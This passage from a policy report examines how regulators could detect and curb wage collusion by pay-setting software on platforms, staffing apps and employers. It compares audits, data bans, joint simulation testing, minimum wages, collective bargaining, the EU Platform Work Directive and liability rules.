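| Inspection of code, goals and inputs | A regulator or court with confidential access | Harmless use of shared data | The program learned behaviour that its code does not describe |

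### Platforms, staffing apps and ordinary employers

The regret audit suits ride-hailing and delivery platforms best. They make enough offers to supply the data, can vary pay from one job to the next, and know what the customer paid. Uber's 15 million trips a month in New York City would provide a million observations in about two days. The auditor would also have to account for the customers a platform gains when higher pay attracts more drivers and shortens waiting times. If a platform failed the audit, the regulator could test its program alongside its rival's to find out why.

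When one staffing app sets shift rates for several competing hospitals, investigators should first inspect the app, mainly to learn whose profit it maximises and whether it uses one hospital's private data to set another's pay. They could also apply Harrington's test of whether recommended pay falls as more competitors subscribe. A regret audit of each hospital would be harder because nobody knows exactly how much revenue a nurse's shift adds. But if a hospital sometimes pays an agency $80 an hour to fill the same kind of shift, the work is presumably worth at least that much to it, so the auditor could rule out lower figures.

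Ordinary employers change salaries too rarely for a regret audit. A manager also often makes the final decision, so testing the software would reveal only part of how they set pay. Estimates from production and cost data are more promising here, particularly for a tax or statistics agency that already holds accounts for a whole industry. The estimates would work best against strong, lasting collusion, since the Belgian cartel took four years to show up. They could not show whether employers had agreed to hold pay down or their software had learned to do so. An investigator would have to establish that from contracts, emails and the software itself.

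## What oversight of pay-setting systems would require

Investigators can look for wage collusion only after workers have lost pay, and may need years of data to find it. Regulators could also set rules for pay-setting software in advance, or adopt measures that raise low pay whatever its cause. The table shows which causes of low pay each measure could reduce.

| Measure | Monopsony power | Individualised pay | Shared vendor | Tacit collusion between programs |
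|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on pooling rivals' private pay data | No | No | Yes | Slightly |
| Ban on reacting to rivals' advertised pay | No | No | Slightly | Uncertain |
| Ban on setting pay from personal data | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rules on design and training | No | No | Partly | Uncertain |
| Testing competitors' programs together | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Ranking jobs by pay | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
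| Minimum wage | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Collective bargaining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay transparency | Partly | Partly | Could worsen it | Could worsen it |
| Right to an explanation | No | Partly | Slightly | No |

### Rules on what the software may use

Chen (2026) argues in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* that regulators of pricing software should focus on its data, its design and the role of vendors, instead of stretching collusion law to cover machines. A ban on pooling competitors' private pay data would follow this approach. The best evidence for such a ban comes from rental housing, where coordination among users of the same software seems to have raised rent by about $25 a month per apartment. The terms of RealPage's settlement could serve as a model.

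The evidence better supports a ban on live or employer-level data than a ban on all benchmarking. Firms could still use older statistics drawn from many employers. A full ban would go too far, given that pay in low-skill jobs rose by 5 to 7 per cent in Cullen and colleagues' study after firms gained access to a benchmark.

A stricter rule would stop software from reacting to rivals' advertised wages. This would prevent the fast matching that lowered pay in the two-employer model, and Possnig's results suggest that programs have more scope to collude when they react to more information. But Dawid and colleagues' programs settled on very low pay without seeing their rival's wage, and Wu and Zeevi's sellers could end up charging too much because they ignored each other. The rule could also hurt workers directly. Employers respond to a rival's raise with their own both to retaliate and to compete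 for staff, so the rule would sometimes deny workers a raise.

### State bills on surveillance-based pay

Colorado came close to banning pay based on personal data. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), House Bill 1210 would have barred employers from setting individual wages with algorithms that analyse "surveillance data", such as workers' personal characteristics and online behaviour. The bill made an exception if the algorithm used only data about a worker's seniority or tasks and the employer told workers how it used that data. Workers could also have challenged errors in the data. The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 23 and the Senate by 19 to 15.

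Governor Jared Polis vetoed the Colorado bill, HB 26-1210, on 2 June 2026. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026) reports that he considered it too broad and feared it would restrict legitimate discounts for consumers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already objected in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) that the bill could cover common pay tools and create uncertainty for employers. EPIC, a privacy group that had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. A bill limited to wages would avoid the governor's objection about discounts but not the Chamber's objection.

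Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes four laws signed in September that together require human involvement in automated discipline and dismissal, add information about AI to layoff notices, and limit workplace surveillance. None of the four restricts how software sets pay.

A ban on individualised pay would not necessarily raise wages. In the earlier example, Uber earns $20 from each of two trips. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers would accept $10 and the rest need $15. With individual offers, the drivers who would accept $10 earn $14.50 for the first trip and $10 for the second. Under a ban, Uber would profit most by offering everyone $10 for each trip, so these drivers would earn less on the first trip and the others would get no work.

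The ban can also raise pay. If only 40 per cent of drivers would accept $10, and drivers think only about the current trip, Uber gains by offering $10 first to find the ones who will take it. Under a ban, it would pay everyone $15. The evidence on Uber does not show which case is more realistic, so the argument for a ban is stronger on grounds of equal treatment and predictable income than on average pay.

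### Rules on design and training

Requiring pay-setting programs to use experience replay, as Dawid and colleagues' results might suggest, would be an unreliable safeguard. An employer could comply by storing 100 observations instead of 100,000, and in some of their simulations the smaller store let pay fall below the Nash wage. Other deep Q-networks reached high prices in product markets, and the rule would not affect a language model that sets pay without further training. Regulators would also have to revise the rule as software changed.

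A rule about the program's goal would last longer. It could require each employer's software to maximise only that employer's profit. This would stop a vendor from openly coordinating its clients' pay as a cartel, and would cost honest employers almost nothing. It would not stop tacit collusion, because the programs in the simulations colluded even though each was already set to maximise only its own employer's profit.

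Regulators could also require programs to keep experimenting, since the sellers in Wu and Zeevi's study reached competitive prices when they kept experimenting. However, this would make workers' pay vary at random. A limit on how often pay can change would make income more predictable and slow automatic matching. But it would do little to stop patient colluders, and it would prevent a delivery app from raising pay during a sudden rush.

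### Testing competing programs together

A pay-setting program can work properly on its own but collude when it competes with another program. In Dawid and colleagues' study, programs without replay found the most profitable wage when the two employers were not competing for the same workers, but usually colluded when they were. An inspector who tested one of these programs against a fixed set of wages would have missed the collusion.

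A better test would put competing employers' programs into a simulated labour market and let them keep learning. Continued learning matters because Calvano and colleagues' programs mostly stopped colluding when they met new opponents, but largely resumed as they learned further. The tester could vary the number of employers and how quickly workers change jobs, and compare the resulting wages with the Nash wage in each version. This would reveal low pay whether or not the programs had learned to retaliate.

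Ten products can form 55 different pairs and 715 different groups of four, counting those in which more than one employer uses the same product, so a regulator would have to concentrate on combinations that are common in real labour markets. It would also have to keep each program confidential, since employers that could study a rival's code would find it easier to coordinate.

The simulated market is the weakest part of a pre-deployment test. If its workers changed jobs more readily than real ones, the benchmark wage would be too high and harmless software could fail. These tests are therefore more useful for finding dangerous combinations than for certifying that a product is safe. They make the most sense for large platforms and for vendors with many competing clients.

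### Records and continued monitoring

A learning program can change after a regulator approves it. Margins at the German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after both local competitors adopted pricing software, so an inspection at the start would have found no increase. A regulator could require a new test when an employer changes its software, when a close competitor adopts similar software, or when pay falls for months relative to the prices customers pay.

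Monitoring pay-setting systems depends on good records. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) recommends that regulators focus on payroll and timekeeping systems, because they hold the official record of what people earned. An auditor should be able to see what data the pay-setting system used, which rule it applied, what it changed and who approved the change. Investigating collusion would also require records of the offers workers rejected, the other wages the system might have chosen, and the software version in use.

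The records should also show why pay changed. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, makes a similar point about freelancers who stop getting work, which could be due to a platform's ranking, weaker demand or clients' preferences. Records that link each loss of work or pay cut to a date, a type of job and the work available at the time would help separate the possible causes.

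Someone at the employer should be responsible for the pay software and have the power to stop it. If a vendor can change the software remotely, the contract should also name a responsible person at the vendor, so that neither company can blame the other. Detailed audit records create a risk, because an employer could use a history of rejected offers to predict how little each worker will accept. Employers should therefore keep these records separate from the data their pay software uses.

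### Platforms that reward better pay

Mechanical Turk, job boards and staffing apps decide which employers' jobs workers see first, and could give more prominence to employers that pay more. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) used theory and simulated Q-learning sellers to study the equivalent rule for products, which gives more prominence to sellers that charge less, in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*.

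Their simpler rule shows customers only the cheapest products. A price cut then attracts more customers, but the rule gives customers less choice. If sellers compete, customers gain in theory as long as the platform hides no more than about 63 per cent of products. If sellers collude fully despite the rule, prices still fall, but customers lose more from the narrower choice than they save.

Under the dynamic rule, a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra exposure in later periods, provided it does not raise its price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a small margin. This makes it harder for rivals to punish the cut, and in theory even extremely patient sellers cannot sustain collusion. In the simulations, customers sometimes gained more than 35 per cent from the simpler rule but sometimes lost from it. Their gains from the dynamic rule sometimes exceeded 75 per cent.

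In theory, collusion becomes harder to sustain in the two-employer labour market if the platform shows workers only the employer that pays more, or one chosen at random if both pay the same. With e at 0.2, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion rises from 0.26 to 0.5, and the collusive wage rises from 5.2 to 10.4. Workers gain 5.2 in pay but lose the equivalent of 2.6 on average because their jobs suit them less well. They are better off overall, unlike the customers in Johnson and colleagues' model, but employers with a discount factor of 0.9 could still collude.

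The dynamic rule may suit labour markets better, because employers rarely cut pay after raising it. Either rule would have to account for more than the hourly rate. Otherwise a nurse might not see a job at the nearest hospital because another hospital paid slightly more, and employers could raise the advertised wage while offering worse shifts.

A platform may also lack the incentive to adopt such a rule. Johnson and colleagues find that similar rules can raise a platform's profit, depending on how it earns revenue. A staffing app that takes a percentage of each wage might gain from higher pay, but could lose hospitals to an app that kept pay low. Ride-hailing companies could not use the rule, because each sets its own drivers' pay and hosts no competing employers.

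### Minimum wages and collective bargaining

A minimum wage limits underpayment without requiring anyone to prove its cause. In Sharma's simulations of the Indian garment industry, a higher minimum could raise employment as well as pay. But a minimum above what some workers add to revenue would eliminate jobs, and one below the Nash wage could become a focal point for collusion.

The value of a pay guarantee for gig workers depends heavily on which hours it covers. In California, a 2020 referendum guaranteed app-based drivers 120 per cent of the local minimum wage, but only from when they receive a job. A worker-led study later found that Uber and Lyft drivers in the state earned $6.20 an hour, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. In Kala's national sample, drivers spent slightly more than half their time waiting between trips. If California drivers wait as much, a guarantee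 of 120 per cent of the state's 2025 minimum wage, or $19.80 per hour on a job, would be worth less than $10 per hour of driving and waiting combined.

Collective bargaining addresses all four causes, because a union can negotiate over how software sets pay and threaten to withdraw many workers at once. If a union wins too high a wage, employment could fall, and strikes hurt both sides. Bargaining is harder where companies can use software to penalise workers who take part. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised workers who missed shifts, even if they were sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

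### The two effects of pay transparency

Pay transparency can weaken employers' power over wages by helping workers find better jobs, which makes the supply of labour to each employer more elastic. Kamp and colleagues' simulations also suggest that salary information can help workers negotiate.

The same information helps employers notice a rival's raise and respond to it, as Masur and Posner warn. The danger is greatest where only a few employers compete, because each can tell which rival changed its pay and has a lot to gain from coordinating. Workers in these markets may also have the most to gain from knowing what other employers pay, so exempting such markets would not be an easy solution.

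A public agency could collect current data on each employer's pay in confidence and publish only older averages for large groups. This would help investigators more than job seekers, who need to know today's offers. Those are hard to hide from competitors because anyone can pose as an applicant, much as Yardi's agents posed as renters. A sensible compromise is to tell applicants what a job pays and how the employer calculates it, without giving employers a live feed of everyone's wages. Studies that compared concentrated and competitive labour markets before and after a disclosure law would help show whether disclosure helps workers more than it helps employers hold wages down.

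### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), already includes several of these measures. It covers automated decisions about earnings, including the price of a single job, and most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

Platforms must disclose the main factors their software uses, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision the software made or supported. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about them while they are not working or offering to work. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. The staff who oversee the software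 must have the authority to override it, and the law protects them from dismissal for doing so.

These duties address individualised pay much better than collusion. The bans cover certain personal data but not rivals' wages, and a platform evaluates its own software without testing it beside a competitor's. An explanation might also reveal little. If two programs had learned to keep pay at $18, each company could truthfully explain that $18 had earned it the most profit. An evaluation every two years is also infrequent for software that changes pay hourly, since it could make about 17,500 changes between evaluations.

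Two other provisions could help more. The directive presumes that platform workers are employees when there are signs that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers classed as employees can claim the minimum wage. The directive also lets workers have a platform transfer their data to a third party, so a union or research group could combine many workers' records, as the Workers' Algorithm Observatory did for Kala's study.

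Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had completed consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Unions fear that some countries will use the process to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

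Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December. The upper house of Germany's parliament had asked the government for one and proposed that food-delivery platforms employ their couriers directly (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Late countries risk fines. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting a different directive, on whistle-blowers, too late.

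### Liability without an agreement

None of these measures makes tacit collusion itself unlawful. As Johnson and colleagues explain, the law could either require an explicit agreement or define collusion as high prices supported by a reward-punishment scheme. In 2018, Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that use such a scheme to support high prices. A court can examine a program in a way that it can't examine a strategy in a manager's head. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies could obtain the evidence by subpoenaing the software and testing it in a simulated industry.

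For wages, an employer would be liable if its program kept pay low by retaliating against rivals' raises, but not if the program had failed to discover that a raise was profitable, even though workers would lose just as much. The simulations suggest this second case may be common. A law based on Hartline and colleagues' regret audit would cover both cases but also penalise employers that set pay badly or react slowly.

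Employers could reasonably object that they cannot predict what their program will learn when it runs alongside a competitor's. American courts have long allowed tacit collusion, partly to avoid discouraging legitimate competition, and Chen quotes a federal appeals court that said in 2015 that it "probably shouldn't be" illegal. Chen also notes proposals to make the designers of collusive algorithms liable. Holding designers liable would make sense where a vendor controls the code and its clients cannot inspect it, but less sense where the outcome depends on another company's program.

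A regulator could partly address this objection by first ordering the employer to retrain or replace the software, and imposing penalties only if the employer refused. Such an order would not compensate workers for lost pay, but it would spare employers large damages based on a test that still produces errors.

### The case against new rules

Pay-setting software has benefits that regulation could reduce. After Uber switched to algorithmic pay, drivers seem to have waited less between trips, and passengers seem to have paid lower fares. Automated payroll may also prevent arithmetic mistakes, although one wrong rule can leave a whole workforce underpaid.

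The direct evidence of harm from wage collusion by learning programs is thin because it comes almost entirely from simulations. Manne and colleagues urge regulators of labour markets to proceed case by case and to study specific practices before expanding enforcement. They also point out that lower labour costs can benefit consumers. This is a fair argument about software that makes work more efficient, but a weaker defence of collusion, which transfers money from workers to employers and, where some people stop working, also reduces output.

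Studying specific practices, as they advise, also requires data that employers rarely disclose. Requiring large platforms to keep records and give regulators confidential access would provide that data without restricting how anyone sets pay. Mandatory joint testing or liability for what a program learns would cost much more, and is harder to justify until regulators find a problem in those records.

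Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they are proportionally highest for small employers and could drive some of them out of the market, leaving workers with fewer employers to choose from. A café that uses payroll software only to multiply hours by a fixed rate should not have to test it. A staffing app that sets nurses' pay at every hospital in a city could affect the whole market, and its operator already has most of the data an auditor would need.
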